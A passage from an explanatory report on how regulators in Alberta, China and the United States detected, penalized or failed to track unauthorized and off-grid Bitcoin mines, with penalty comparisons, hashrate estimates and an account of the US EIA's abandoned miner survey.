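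No resident had formally objected to Mojek's plan, and only the municipality had asked to take part. The AUC found the problems by questioning the company, which it could do because Mojek had applied. At Kirkwall, the AUC had no reason to ask anything for most of a year because nobody had applied or complained.

### What the Alberta penalties cost

The table compares the five unauthorized plants with Mojek's proposal.

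| Plant | Size | Time without approval | How officials learned of it | Penalty | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sturgeon (Link Global) | 5 MW | 364 days | Noise complaints | C$346,500 plus costs for Link Global's plants together | Closed and moved |
| Kirkwall (Link Global) | 3.5 MW | 426 days | Included in settlement | Included above | Ordered to close |
| Westlock (Link Global) | 8.85 MW | 265 days | Not stated by the AUC | Included above | Closed after staff sought an order |
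| Red Willow (Avex) | 3.55 MW | 243 days | Noise complaints | C$241,477 | Closed |
| Brazeau County (Energy Sustain) | 1.475 MW | 105 days | Noise complaint | C$10,000 | Smaller generator installed |
| Gage (Mojek) | 96 MW | None | Company applied | None | Refused |

Dividing each penalty by the electricity generated gives a rough idea of how severe it was. If Link Global's three plants had run at full power, except on the nights when Sturgeon was shut, they would have generated about 127,000 megawatt-hours. The C$346,500 penalty comes to less than C$3 per megawatt-hour. On the same basis, Avex paid about C$12. Energy Sustain's generator was much larger than its mine needed, so counting only the electricity for the 87 machines makes more sense, and gives roughly C$15.

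A mine with fairly modern machines earns about US$54 per megawatt-hour even at the very low hashprice of November 30, 2026. None of these penalties would have exceeded about a quarter of that. The C$7.1 million initially sought from Link Global would have been about C$100 per megawatt-hour for Sturgeon and Kirkwall, enough to make a miner seriously consider applying for permission before starting.

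It is also odd that Link Global paid the least per megawatt-hour, since it had the most plants and started one of them during an investigation. Avex cooperated and paid about four times as much per megawatt-hour, mainly because its settlement included repayment of earnings. A regulator that bases penalties on earnings needs a way to estimate those earnings when a company doesn't produce its accounts. For a Bitcoin mine, it could make a reasonable estimate from the generator's fuel use, the machines' efficiency and the hashprice.

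### Pennsylvania and Colorado

Mines in the United States also started before they had permission. Diversified Energy, which owns many old gas wells, began mining at a Pennsylvania site called Longhorn Pad A in December 2022 but did not have a permit until December 2023. The equipment was gone by March 2025. Diversified denies that it abandoned the wells.

After a mine is removed, the well's owner may still plan to use the well. But if the mine was the only user of the gas, the well no longer has a use, and somebody must eventually pay to plug it. A regulator who approves a mine therefore has reason to ask what will happen to the well when mining is no longer profitable.

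In Adams County, Colorado, an inspector found one of Renegade's mining units, and the county later sued. Officials may know about a well, but to find a mine there, an inspector has to visit and recognize that the metal box beside the well is a data center.

Colorado's oil and gas commission later issued its guidance on mining and surveyed local governments. Surveying them was a sensible way to find out about the computers because they decide on land use, but they could report only the mines they already knew about.

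### Ignorance or evasion

Most of the early Alberta cases look more like ignorance than evasion. The statement that Link Global was unaware of the rules comes from a negotiated settlement, so it deserves some caution. But a company trying to hide would be unlikely to put four gas engines near a housing development. Energy Sustain and its partner told the county and the neighbors about their generator. Avex shut its plant when asked. For Longhorn Pad A, the dates alone don't show whether Diversified misunderstood the rules or chose not to wait.

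Westlock is harder to excuse because Link Global knew that Alberta had rules for power plants and started a larger one without checking whether it complied. By the time Westlock opened, the company had already commissioned noise surveys at Sturgeon in response to an official investigation. Two days before the opening, it had bought Block One's machines, which dealt with one of the legal objections to its other plants. The 2022 decision made no finding on whether Link Global deliberately hid Westlock from the AUC.

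Honest mistakes are more likely off-grid, because no utility is involved to tell a miner that it needs permission. The miner may deal only with an oil company that is glad to have a customer. Even when other officials know about a plant, the responsible regulator may not. Brazeau County had heard about the generator before it started, but the AUC's enforcement staff began investigating only after the complaint.

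Simpler rules can prevent many of these mistakes. Alberta did this in 2022 by replacing the five-part self-assessment with an application for every new plant between 1 and 10 MW. A company that wants to avoid the regulator can ignore the new rule as easily as the old one, so the regulator can still catch it only if someone finds the plant.

### Sites without neighbors

Complaints are a good way to detect unapproved plants where people live nearby. Residents near the Sturgeon and Brazeau County plants complained within weeks or months, at no cost to the regulator. The Greystone Manor resident who reported the plant running at night was also checking whether Link Global obeyed the AUC's order. At Kirkwall, nobody lived close enough to complain or check compliance.

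Avex's neighbors heard its plant from almost 3 kilometers away, so distance does not reliably hide a mine. But noise is fairly easy to reduce. Straw bales brought two of the Alberta plants within the noise limit, and Energy Sustain's replacement generator was smaller and quieter. These measures help neighbors and also make an unauthorized mine less likely to attract attention.

Alberta's enforcement record includes only the unauthorized mines that officials found, so it can't be used to estimate what share went undetected. It also overstates how common noise problems were, because officials found most of these mines through noise complaints.

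The Alberta Utilities Commission's list of enforcement decisions has the same limitation. It includes an October 2023 settlement with Persist Oil and Gas that may also be about mining. An Alberta court later barred the company from mining at a compressor site. No decision title after Energy Sustain's May 2024 settlement identifies a miner, although an April 2026 decision on a power facility doesn't name the company involved. Miners may have begun to follow the new rules, switched to generators below 1 MW, or left because mining paid less. They may also be operating where nobody has complained.

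To find out, regulators would have to inspect some sites that nobody had complained about. Gas records could help them choose which ones. Colorado requires oil companies to report gas used for mining as "Sold", so a well there that has gas sales but no pipeline very likely has a generator beside it.

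## Did mining at remote dams survive China's ban?

Bitcoin mining in China survived the government's 2021 ban, but mining at small dams probably shrank much more than mining in the country as a whole. China's mining industry had been the largest in the world, a far bigger target than the five small power plants Alberta's regulator caught. Much of it operated in summer near dams in remote valleys, where few people could have complained. China still ranked third in the world in mid-2026, but the later evidence of mining points mostly to Xinjiang, where miners had relied on coal power. Officials can also find a dam more easily than a trailer at a gas well.

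### Dams with more water than customers

The first Bitcoin miners came to Sichuan, a mountainous province in southwestern China, around 2014. They set up near small hydropower stations that were not connected to the national grid, according to an essay in Society and Space. The stations dated from a drive to electrify the countryside in the decades after 1950. Many were so remote that they were difficult to connect to the grid, according to TIME's *Why China Is Cracking Down on Bitcoin Mining*.

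Jiang Zhuoer, founder of the mining company BTC.TOP, says in the South China Morning Post's *Sichuan takes lenient stance on bitcoin mining amid national crackdown* that generation triples in the high-water season, while air conditioning raises demand by only 30%. By those figures, a valley that used all of its dam's output in the dry season would use only 43% of the dam's output in the summer.

The surplus made power cheap. TechNode's *Markets, not floods, will drown bitcoin miners* (2020) gives wet-season prices as low as $10 per megawatt-hour. The median miner in the 2024 Cambridge survey paid $45. By some accounts, miners used as much as 10% of Sichuan's electricity.

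Mining was legal in China at the time, but taking power straight from a dam was not. Miners were supposed to buy hydropower through the national grid, which cost more than a direct connection but less than power elsewhere in China. TechNode reports that many miners built beside the dams anyway and bypassed the grid. Many of Sichuan's off-grid mines therefore broke electricity law well before 2021, much as Link Global's plants in Alberta later did.

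Miners could break the rules without hiding from the state, which owned some of the dams. Caixin Global's *The Fall of China’s Last Bitcoin Mining Haven* (2021) describes a businessman who negotiated with a state-owned hydropower plant to build a mine in Heishui County, about 300 kilometers from the provincial capital. The manager he appointed in late 2019 watched it being built.

The rain that made hydropower cheap also put mines at risk. In June 2020, debris swept away a hydropower station in western Sichuan and destroyed many mines. The miners TechNode contacted were not worried, because floods destroyed a few mines every year but gave the rest cheap power.

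### Trucking the machines after the rain

A dam that triples its output in summer has much less power to spare in winter. Rather than leave their machines idle for half the year, many miners trucked them each autumn to Xinjiang, in the far northwest, where coal plants ran all year. Fortune (2021) puts the journey at up to 3,000 miles.

The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, a research group at the business school that ran the 2024 survey, was the first to measure this migration. *New data reveals timeline of China's bitcoin mining exodus* (Rauchs, 2021) reports that Sichuan's share of China's hashrate rose from 14.9% at the start of the 2020 wet season to 61.1% at its peak. Over the same months, Xinjiang's share fell from 55.1% to 9.6%. Sichuan's gain nearly matches Xinjiang's loss, as one would expect if largely the same machines moved from Xinjiang to Sichuan.

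Other estimates suggest the dams played an even bigger role. Alex de Vries, who studies Bitcoin's energy use, told Fortune that Sichuan and Yunnan, the province to its south, produced 80% of China's bitcoins in the rainy months. The investment firm CoinShares estimated that 65% of the world's mining took place in China and 54% in Sichuan, according to The Block's *Chinese bitcoin miners control 65% of the crypto network's processing power*. By those estimates, Sichuan did 83% of China's mining.

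These figures are all for provinces, so none of them gives the share of mining that was off-grid. A mine in Sichuan could be a shed wired to an isolated dam or a warehouse with an ordinary grid contract.

### Model enterprises and sudden orders

Local officials in Sichuan had good reason to like miners, because they bought power that would otherwise have been wasted. In 2019 the province set up six "model zones" in remote areas to use up surplus hydropower. One of them, Liangshan, attracted five "big data" projects that turned out to be Bitcoin mines, according to the Chinese crypto blogger Colin Wu.

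Official policy also kept changing. In April 2020 several prefectures announced hydropower parks, where selected technology companies would get cheap power near the dams. In May the province's financial regulator told prefectures to withdraw from mining, but in June the list of companies chosen for the parks included several miners. Sichuan's grid operator expected the industry's power use to double within a year as mines moved into the parks. The province was trying to get miners to pay taxes and buy electricity through the grid, so off-grid mining at dams was under pressure even while mining as a whole was welcome.

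The national crackdown began in the coal regions. Inner Mongolia closed 35 mining companies between January and April 2021, and its largest city, Baotou, asked residents to report mines, especially those posing as data centers to get cheap land and power. Sichuan was slower to act at first. The South China Morning Post reported that miners there had until September to leave, which would have let them use most of the summer's hydropower.

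Sichuan's mines had about three weeks before officials told power companies, on June 18, 2021, to cut off 26 suspected mines within two days. Barrett's *China is rationing hydropower—and Bitcoin mines are getting cut off* (2021) attributes the order to the national planning commission, but China Daily's *Sichuan targets virtual currency mining* (2021) names Sichuan's own commission and energy administration. Nine of the 26 mines had won praise as model enterprises, according to Feng and Borak's *Bitcoin dreams dry up in China as country’s last mining refuge falls*.

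On September 24 the national commission and ten other authorities issued a notice banning new mining projects nationwide. Beijing would also take the ban into account when it assessed how well local governments were saving energy, according to Xinhua's *China to tighten clampdown on virtual currency mining* (2021), so local officials who tolerated a mine now risked a bad assessment.

### Had the surplus disappeared?

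Barrett argues that Sichuan and Yunnan turned against miners because they no longer had power to spare. Drought had cut Yunnan's hydropower output in April 2021 to 11% below its April 2019 level, while demand in the province had risen by 30% in a year. Yunnan had gone from three aluminum smelters to eight, which used 18% of its electricity. Factories in Guangdong, 800 miles to the east, also depended on Yunnan's dams. Miners lost the dams' power to better customers, much as a wellhead miner can lose its gas to a pipeline.

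This explanation fits Yunnan better than Sichuan. Sichuan's shutdown came in June, just as the rivers were rising, and local officials had wanted to wait until September. Yicai Global's *China Small Hydropower Plant Owners Want Out Due to Operational Issues* reports that in the previous year, hydropower stations had released enough unused water to generate 30.1 TWh, roughly a quarter of what the whole Bitcoin network then used in a year. Dams in the mountains can spill water even while factory cities are short of power, because the transmission lines between them can be full.

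Carbon emissions alone can't explain the ban either, since it covered mines at dams as well as those running on coal. In the September notice, the government also criticized mining for contributing little to the economy, and Barrett reports that crypto enthusiasts blamed Beijing's distrust of money it couldn't control. The government probably had several motives. Whatever they were, using power that nobody else could buy did not protect a miner at an isolated dam once the national government had decided to ban the whole industry.

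### The 246 power stations in Yunnan

Yunnan provides the best evidence on how much mining relied on direct supply from dams. Forkast's *China’s Yunnan province eradicates illegal power supply for Bitcoin mining* reports that by the end of September 2021, the province's energy authority had identified 246 small and midsize hydropower stations and ordered them to stop supplying miners. The authority said this would save about 2 TWh of electricity a year.

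That averages 0.93 MW per station over the year. If miners took all the power in the six wettest months, the average during those months would be about 1.9 MW. Either way, a typical mine at a Yunnan dam was close in size to one Crusoe module. Together, the 246 stations supplied an average of 228 MW, nearly as much as the capacity of all the trailers Crusoe said it had deployed.

Barrett puts Yunnan's share of world mining before the crackdown at about 5%. The Block cites a Cambridge estimate from around that time of 114 TWh a year for the whole network, which would give Yunnan about 5.7 TWh. The stations on the authority's list would then have supplied about a third of the province's mining. This figure is rough, because the authority may have missed some stations and some miners had presumably left before it finished counting. But it suggests that dams directly supplied a large part of Yunnan's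 mining, though not most of it.

The authority's claim to have eliminated the illegal supply comes from its own social media post, and nobody seems to have checked it. Still, finding the stations was manageable, because a dam has a fixed location and an owner and is usually on a government list. Sichuan's water department, for example, was already reviewing 5,131 small hydropower stations for environmental reasons. By the end of June 2021 it had suspended 1,360 of them, as Forkast reported.

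Those closures and the ban both hurt the owners of small dams. Borak, in *Hydropower plants go on sale in China amid mining crackdown*, links a wave of advertisements for small stations to the loss of mining customers. Yicai Global disagrees, saying owners wanted to sell because of the environmental review and because few people would live alone at a remote station all year. Both explanations could easily be true, and a station losing money for either reason would have had more to gain from a miner who paid well and asked for secrecy.

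### How Cambridge located the miners

Estimates of how much mining survived in China began with the internet. A mine has to connect to its pool's server, and the pool can see its IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection and usually gives away its country. Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Methodology* explains how this becomes a map:

1. Each participating pool adds up the hashrate from addresses in each country and, for China and the United States, in each province or state.
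2. The pool sends Cambridge only the totals, so Cambridge never sees an individual miner's address.
3. Cambridge combines the pools and assumes that the rest of the network has the same distribution.

Four mining pools (BTC.com, Poolin, ViaBTC and Foundry) supplied the map's data for most of 2021. The participating pools handled between 32% and 38% of the world's hashrate, so the map is an extrapolation from about a third of the network. Most of the pools had started in China, where miners may have been especially likely to use them.

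Miners can also hide their location with a virtual private network (VPN), which routes their traffic through a server elsewhere, so the pool receives that server's address instead of theirs. Cambridge was correcting for this before the ban. One pool's data showed an implausible amount of mining in Zhejiang, on China's east coast, so Cambridge divided that hashrate proportionally among the other Chinese provinces in the pool's data. Sichuan's seasonal shares may therefore include some hashrate that Cambridge placed there by guesswork.

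Cambridge argues that VPNs normally distort the map only moderately, because the detour slows a miner's connection and loses him money. But if a detour through Europe added 0.3 seconds, he would work on an outdated block for that long about once every ten minutes and lose only about 0.05% of his income. Anyone who risked losing all his machines would gladly give up that much to appear to be in Germany. Miners on satellite links at oil wells already put up with longer delays.

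### Two months at zero

Before the ban, China's share of world hashrate fell from 75.5% in September 2019 to 46% in April 2021, as miners elsewhere expanded. After the ban, Cambridge's figure for China dropped to zero in July and August 2021, then rose in September to 30.47 exahashes (quintillions of guesses) per second, or 22.29% of the world total. China's share was 21.11% in January 2022.

Most Chinese miners did switch off at first. Rauchs (2021), in *Geographic shift*, reports that the world's hashrate fell by 38% in June, which rerouting could not have caused. The Block's *Data supports notion that China's bitcoin mining dominance faded* puts the drop at more than 50% from a peak in mid-May. The estimates differ partly because analysts can't observe hashrate directly and have to infer it from how quickly new blocks appear, which varies by chance from day to day.

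The zero for August is harder to believe. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022) points out that miners could hardly have found or built enough hidden sites for 30 EH/s in a single month. Its explanation is that many had kept running behind foreign addresses and later felt safe enough to use Chinese ones.

Cambridge's own figures support this. The United States had 42.74 EH/s in August, or 35.40% of the total, so the whole network had about 121 EH/s. In September, by the same method, it had about 137. The network therefore grew by only 16 EH/s in a month when China apparently gained 30, which means that the rest of the world must have lost about 14. But miners were rushing to set up abroad at the time, and Kazakhstan's hashrate was still rising. It is much more likely that about 14 EH/s of Chinese mining was already running in August and the map had placed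 it in other countries. On that reading, nearly half of the apparent comeback was a change of address. (The calculation inherits the errors of the sample, so the true share could be quite different.)

Some of those machines may have appeared on the August map under Ireland and Germany. The map showed the two countries with a combined 9% of the world's hashrate, although Cambridge knew of no significant mining in either.

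Cambridge also says that off-grid electricity and small, scattered sites were among the main ways that miners hid from the authorities. This is the most direct support for the idea that miners hid at dams after the ban, but Cambridge's source is a December 2021 CNBC report on China's underground mining. The pool data couldn't support the claim, because an IP address doesn't show whether a machine gets its power from a dam, a coal plant or an office socket.

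The map counts an off-grid mine in its country's total if the mine uses one of the four pools, but nobody can tell it apart from the other mines. *The Unintended Carbon Consequences of Bitcoin Mining Bans* (Ibañez, Ladda and colleagues, 2024) is therefore not quite right to criticize the map for leaving out off-grid mines. Ibañez and colleagues searched company filings, news and social media for known off-grid mines, which works for companies that want publicity but would miss a miner hiding at a dam in Sichuan.

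### China's share since 2022

The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin Mining Map* still ends in January 2022. The main source since then has been Hashrate Index, a data service run by the mining company Luxor. Its *Top 10 Bitcoin Mining Countries of 2026* (2026) says it combines pool data with data on sales of mining machines and the software miners install. The sales data helps because a VPN can hide a miner's location from a pool but not where its machines were delivered. But Hashrate Index doesn't publish the weights, so outsiders can't reproduce its numbers, and the two halves of the table below are not strictly comparable.

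| Date | China's share of world hashrate | Hashrate (EH/s) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2019 | 75.5% | – | Cambridge |
| April 2021 | 46% | – | Cambridge |
| July and August 2021 | 0% | 0 | Cambridge |
| September 2021 | 22.3% | 30 | Cambridge |
| January 2022 | 21.1% | about 40 | Cambridge |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 14.1% | 145 | Hashrate Index |
| First quarter of 2026 | 11.7% | 125 | Hashrate Index |
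| Second quarter of 2026 | 12.0% | 120 | Hashrate Index |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 12.2% | 115 | Hashrate Index |

China's share of Bitcoin mining fell by a third between January 2022 and the estimate in Hashrate Index's *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (2025), but its hashrate more than tripled because the whole network had grown so much. Power use would have risen less, since newer machines are more efficient. Miners can't have been relying on equipment left over from before the ban, so someone was shipping new machines into China even though it prohibited new mines.

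Philpot (2026), in *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update*, attributes the drop at the start of 2026 to shutdowns in Xinjiang in December 2025, when about 400,000 machines went offline. The estimated loss was 20 EH/s, which works out to only 50 trillion guesses a second per machine, about a third of what a good machine from 2022 could do. Either the machines were old, many of them restarted elsewhere, or the count was too high.

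China's hashrate fell by 4% from the second quarter to the third, while the world's fell by 6.3% and that of the United States by 8%, as low prices drove out miners everywhere. Philpot says in the third-quarter update that enforcement in Xinjiang was still reducing China's hidden capacity, but these figures show little sign of it. If the government had still been closing mines at a significant rate, China's hashrate should have fallen by more than low prices alone would have caused.

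### How many of the hidden machines are at dams?

Industry sources mention Xinjiang most often. Miner Weekly's *Bitcoin's Shadow Hash in Xinjiang, China* (2025) relays accounts heard throughout 2025 from people in the trade about brokers shipping large batches of machines there, along with unconfirmed rumors of police raids. It says that Chinese mining had simply "moved off-grid" after the ban, but it offers no evidence about how these mines get their power. Xinjiang's mines ran mainly on coal before the ban. A large mine there could be on the public grid or beside a power plant, but it is very unlikely to be at a small dam.

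Other miners hid in cities. When the government of Jiangsu, a rich province on the east coast, traced miners by their IP addresses, it found 21% of the addresses inside government agencies, public schools and enterprises, The Block reported. Those miners were using grid power that someone else paid for. The province said the machines consumed about 260,000 kilowatt-hours a day, or nearly 11 MW, and made more than 10,000 trillion guesses a second. Bitcoin machines with that output would need about a tenth of the power at most, so many of these were probably mining other currencies on ordinary computers. Their combined output was negligible for Bitcoin, at about 0.03% of what Cambridge estimated for all of China in September 2021.

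Miners also hid in data centers. In 2022, Shanghai's Commission of Economy and Informatization ordered the city's data center operators to check their own sites and their customers for mining, and to sign a pledge not to take part. Operators who broke the pledge faced higher electricity prices and a mark on their credit record. The order implies that officials thought some mining was taking place in ordinary buildings with spare capacity and a good grid connection.

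Small dams could host only a fraction of the mining that remains in China. With fairly modern machines (20 J/TH), the country's 115 EH/s would draw 2.3 GW. If each hydropower station hosted a mine of the average Yunnan size, that would take about 2,500 stations running all year, or 1,200 if miners worked only in the wet half. Older machines would require more stations. Sichuan had fewer than 4,000 small stations left after the suspensions of 2021. Larger dams could each host more machines, but they mostly sell to the grid, and a 20 MW shortfall in their supply is hard to explain.

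Some mining at dams has very likely continued. With electricity at $10 per megawatt-hour, even fairly old machines that lose money almost everywhere else would still be profitable. A mine of one or two megawatts in a valley with no grid connection would not appear in a utility's records, and a local dam owner with no other customer would have little reason to report it.

The old migration has probably ended, as Cambridge suspects. Trucking thousands of machines across China twice a year is hard to do secretly. Hidden miners at dams would more likely leave their machines in place and switch them off in winter, so China's hashrate should rise each summer and fall after October. It did fall between the fourth quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, and part of the drop that Philpot attributes to Xinjiang could be seasonal. But one year of quarterly estimates can't establish a seasonal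 pattern, especially when that year included a price slump and reported shutdowns.

### Mining with hydropower in the open

Outside China, hydropower has become one of the steadier energy sources for miners. Paraguay, where miners use power from the Itaipú dam, had a hashrate of 44 EH/s in the third quarter of 2026, and Ethiopia had 23 EH/s. Both countries' hashrates had grown by at least a quarter in a year, while China's had shrunk.

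Ethiopia's miners get most of their power from the Grand Ethiopian Renaissance Dam. They need a permit to use it, and in mid-2025 the government stopped issuing new ones because the grid was under strain. Mining still grew from 20 EH/s in late 2025 to 27.5 EH/s in early 2026, as companies finished sites that already had approval. By the second quarter it had fallen to 25 EH/s. Philpot thinks honoring the existing permits gave operators confidence. It also let the government limit the industry without searching for miners, which Yunnan had to do dam by dam.

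Ethiopia is still a poor guide to off-grid mining, since the limits of its grid led to the freeze. The state, which regulates mining, is also seeking ownership stakes in new mines through its holding company, Ethiopian Investment Holdings.

The Democratic Republic of Congo, which also has large hydropower potential, had a hashrate of only about 0.3 EH/s at the start of 2026, down from 0.5 a year earlier. That is 6 to 9 MW of machines, which could fit at a handful of sites or even one. Philpot attributes the decline to costs and closer attention from regulators.

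Venezuela's government reaffirmed a total ban on mining in May 2026, yet the country's estimated hashrate rose from about 5 to 6 EH/s between the second and third quarters. Hashrate Index's contributor on Venezuela says the state runs most of the machines, using power that the national grid can't deliver to anyone else, while the police pursue private miners who draw on the supply to people's homes.

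## How much did governments know about where the mines were?

Officials in Yunnan could look for miners at a known set of dams, but the United States government had no such list. In early 2024 it knew both the size and location of only 52 cryptocurrency mines. It ordered 82 mining companies to report their power use, but miners sued, and it dropped the order within five weeks of issuing it. The forms it collects from power plants leave out generators with no grid connection, so they don't help it find off-grid mines.

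### A known total and an unknown map

Anyone can estimate the hashrate of the whole Bitcoin network, because the mining difficulty is public and determines the average number of guesses it takes to find a block. Multiplying that number by the blocks found in a day, then dividing by 86,400 seconds, gives the hashrate in guesses per second. The main source of error is chance, which typically moves the daily count of about 144 blocks by about 12 in either direction, or 8%. Over two weeks the error shrinks to about 2%.

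A Bitcoin block doesn't show where the machine that mined it was. Mining pools can see their miners' internet addresses, but miners can disguise those, as many in China did.

The hashrate alone isn't enough to calculate how much power the network uses either, because old machines need several times as much power as new ones for the same work. Cambridge estimated that the network was using 19 GW at the end of January 2024, with a lower bound of 9.1 GW and an upper bound of 44 GW.

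The Energy Information Administration (EIA), the statistical agency of the US Department of Energy, used Cambridge's work to estimate American mining. EIA's *Tracking electricity consumption from U.S. cryptocurrency mining operations* (2024) sets out the calculation:

1. Cambridge estimated that the network used between 67 and 240 TWh in 2023, with a best guess of 120.
2. Cambridge's map gave the United States 37.8% of world mining in January 2022, the last month it covers.
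3. If that share still held, American miners used between 25 and 91 TWh, or 0.6% to 2.3% of the country's electricity.

The second step is weak because the map was two years old and dated from a time when some Chinese miners were posing as foreigners.

### 137 mines from press reports and company accounts

EIA also tried counting mines one by one. Its staff searched trade publications, company accounts, news articles, the internet and mining companies' replies to members of Congress. They identified 137 mines and found the maximum power of 101, but they had both the power and the location for only 52, which were in 21 states.

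The 101 mines could draw up to 10,275 MW in total. The average, about 102 MW, was nearly 14 times the size of Crusoe's operation at the D90 field in Colorado. A search of public sources is more likely to find big companies that report to shareholders, so it probably missed most mines at gas wells. EIA knew that some miners used gas that oil companies would otherwise flare, but it gave no count of them.

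EIA calculated that the listed mines used about 70 TWh a year, assuming they ran at 80% of their maximum, and noted that this was close to the top of its other range. But applying the same American share to Cambridge's best guess gives only 45 TWh, and a list that everyone agrees is incomplete should not give a total more than 50% higher. Perhaps the American share had grown since 2022. Companies may also have reported the power they hoped to use eventually.

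EIA's own records helped somewhat once it knew where to look. It tracked five small power plants in Montana, New York and Pennsylvania whose output rose sharply from 2021, with a growing share of the power used on site. The plants' reports showed the change, but EIA had to rely on press articles and company reports to link it to mining.

### The survey that miners stopped

On January 26, 2024, the White House budget office, which has to approve federal surveys, gave the Energy Information Administration (EIA) emergency permission to survey miners. The Federal Register's *Agency Information Collection Proposed Extension* (2024) describes a mandatory monthly form for 82 companies. They would report on each of their mines so that EIA could see how much electricity the mines used, where the power came from and how fast mining was growing.

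Normally an agency must invite public comment before it starts a survey. EIA asked to skip that step because "public harm is reasonably likely" if it waited, according to its letter in *Cryptocurrency Mining Facilities*. It cited a rise of about 50% in the price of bitcoin over three months, and was concerned that more mining on a strained grid could cause trouble during an unexpected event such as a cold snap. The environmental law group Earthjustice supported the survey, arguing in *U.S. Energy Information Administration Announces It Will Require Cryptocurrency Mining Companies* that grid operators, regulators and the communities around mines needed the data, and that many others had tried and failed to collect it.

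Riot Platforms, a mining company with a large site in Rockdale, Texas, and the Texas Blockchain Council, a trade group, sued on February 22. Baker McKenzie's *To End a Lawsuit, Department of Energy Agrees to Halt Its Survey* (2024) quotes their objections to "contrived and self-inflicted urgency" and "invasive government data collection". They said the emergency procedure broke the law on federal paperwork and that some questions asked for trade secrets. Rowe (2024) reports that they also accused EIA of bowing to political influence. Several Democrats in Congress had been pressing for mandatory reporting since 2022.

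The next day, hours before Riot's answers were due, Judge Alan Albright blocked the survey for 14 days. He found that the plaintiffs had shown they would otherwise suffer "immediate and irreparable injury", according to Bloomberg Law's *Crypto Group Wins Pause on Energy Use Data Disclosure to DOE* (2024). On February 26, EIA's administrator, Joseph DeCarolis, asked the budget office to end the survey (letter attached to DeCarolis, 2024). The two sides settled on March 1, and EIA agreed to destroy any data it had collected, Utility Dive reported.

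The miners had the better argument about procedure. EIA dates the rapid growth of American mining to 2019, so it had years to run an ordinary survey. It opened a normal comment period only on February 9, after the emergency survey had begun, with comments due in April. A rise in the price of bitcoin is also weak evidence of an emergency.

Their complaint about the burden is less convincing. EIA expected each monthly form to take half an hour, at a cost of about $524 per company per year. A mine's maximum power demand is hardly a trade secret, since EIA had already published that two mines in Rockdale could each need up to 500 MW. Monthly power use is more sensitive, because a competitor could combine it with public mining data to estimate a company's costs.

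No court ruled on whether EIA could ask miners the same questions after a proper comment period. Truthout's *Crypto Mining May Use More Electricity Than the Entire State of Washington* notes that federal law lets the agency demand information from any company engaged in "major energy consumption", which surely includes the operator of a 100 MW mine. EIA soon announced that it would try again, this time with a 60-day comment period, according to Inside Climate News' *US Government Launches New Attempt to Gather Data on Electricity Usage*. But it had not done so by April 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cryptocurrency Mining and the Electricity Sector* (2026).

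Later estimates were still imprecise because there was no survey. The Department of Energy estimated that American mining used roughly 25 to 100 TWh of electricity in 2024, a range as wide as the one EIA had started with. Like EIA, the department relied on Cambridge's data.

### Why power-plant forms miss off-grid mines

EIA runs an annual census of power plants, Form EIA-860, which asks for each plant's operator, coordinates and generators. But EIA requires a plant to file only if it meets two conditions:

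- Its generators have a combined rated capacity of at least 1 MW.
- The generators, or the facility they stand in, have a grid connection through which they can draw or deliver power.

A behind-the-meter plant with a grid connection therefore has to file even if it never sells power, but an off-grid plant of any size does not. One Crusoe module, at about 1.25 MW, is large enough to meet the size condition, but it would be exempt at a well with no power line. Form EIA-923, on which plants report their fuel and output, has the same conditions for size and grid connection.

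When EIA renewed its electricity surveys, its notice in the Federal Register (2025) proposed covering more plants to make sure that "all new generating units are accounted for". But the notice listed no change to the grid condition, and the current instructions, approved until July 2029, still include it.

The condition makes sense for an agency concerned with the public power supply. A mine that burns its own gas takes no power from anyone else, so it can't cause a blackout or raise its neighbors' bills. The mines involved were also small in national terms. Crusoe's entire stated capacity in 2025, 250 MW, was about 2.4% of the capacity EIA had found at 101 mines. But if off-grid computing grew much larger, the condition would leave EIA with no routine record of it.

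New York has fuller data on the mines in the state, including how much power they generate themselves. A draft state report from May 2025, summarized by the Congressional Research Service, covers 11 mining operators with a total demand of 7.7 TWh a year. Generators at the mines supply 1.6 TWh of that, or about a fifth. The state used public information, which is easier to gather for 11 operators than for a whole country.

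### A new survey for data centers

In March 2026, EIA started three voluntary pilot surveys of data centers in general, in Texas, Washington state and the area around Washington, DC. It had identified 196 companies with data centers there, and asked each about at least one of its sites. EIA's new administrator, Tristan Abbey, said "We don't have a lot of visibility" into data centers, according to Reuters' *US will roll out pilot surveys to track energy use*.

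Abbey told Senator Elizabeth Warren in a letter from EIA (2026) that the pilots include questions about on-site generation. He planned a second round in at least three more states by the end of September, followed by a mandatory national survey. The pilots would not produce official statistics, and EIA gave each site only some of the questions.

On November 27, 2026, EIA proposed the national version, Form EIA-872. Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026) reports that the form would cover every data center with at least 1 MW of computing capacity, starting in 2027. EIA expects about 1,400 data centers to respond and estimates that the form would take nearly nine hours per site per year, more than the six hours EIA would have asked of each mining company. This time EIA is taking comments first, until January 26, so opponents will find it harder to claim that the agency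 rushed.

The threshold depends on a site's computers, not its power supply, so the survey could be the first from EIA to include large off-grid sites. But EIA hasn't said in its notice whether answering will be mandatory, and it can send the form only to sites it knows about, so it could easily miss an operator with no utility account and no publicity. EIA would also publish only combined totals, so the public would not learn where any particular site is.

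It is also unclear whether EIA would count Bitcoin mines. Its definition of a data center covers buildings, or marked-off parts of buildings, that mainly house servers and related equipment. A warehouse full of ASICs might qualify, but a trailer at a gas well is less likely to.

Other new rules rely on utilities to report their customers, and a company that makes all its own power has no utility to report it. 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026), a Taiwanese summary of foreign news reports, says Congress passed a bill on December 1 that would add computing sites to Form EIA-861, on which electricity companies report their sales. It also says federal regulators approved a register in which utilities would list customers using 50 MW or more.

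### What each source of information shows

A government that wants to oversee a mine needs to know that it exists, how big it is, who owns it and what the computers do. Most sources provide only some of this information.

| Source | Existence | Size | Owner | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permit or grid application | Yes, if the operator applies | Yes | The applicant, who may not own the computers | Usually |
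| Survey | No, officials need a list first | Yes | Usually | Yes |
| Company filings | Yes, if the company publishes accounts | Often, as maximum power | Yes | Yes |
| Power-plant forms | Only with a grid connection | Yes, for the generators | The plant's operator | Only an industry code |
| Satellite images | Yes, if someone looks in the right place | Roughly | No | Rarely |
| Tips and complaints | Yes | Rarely | Sometimes | Sometimes |

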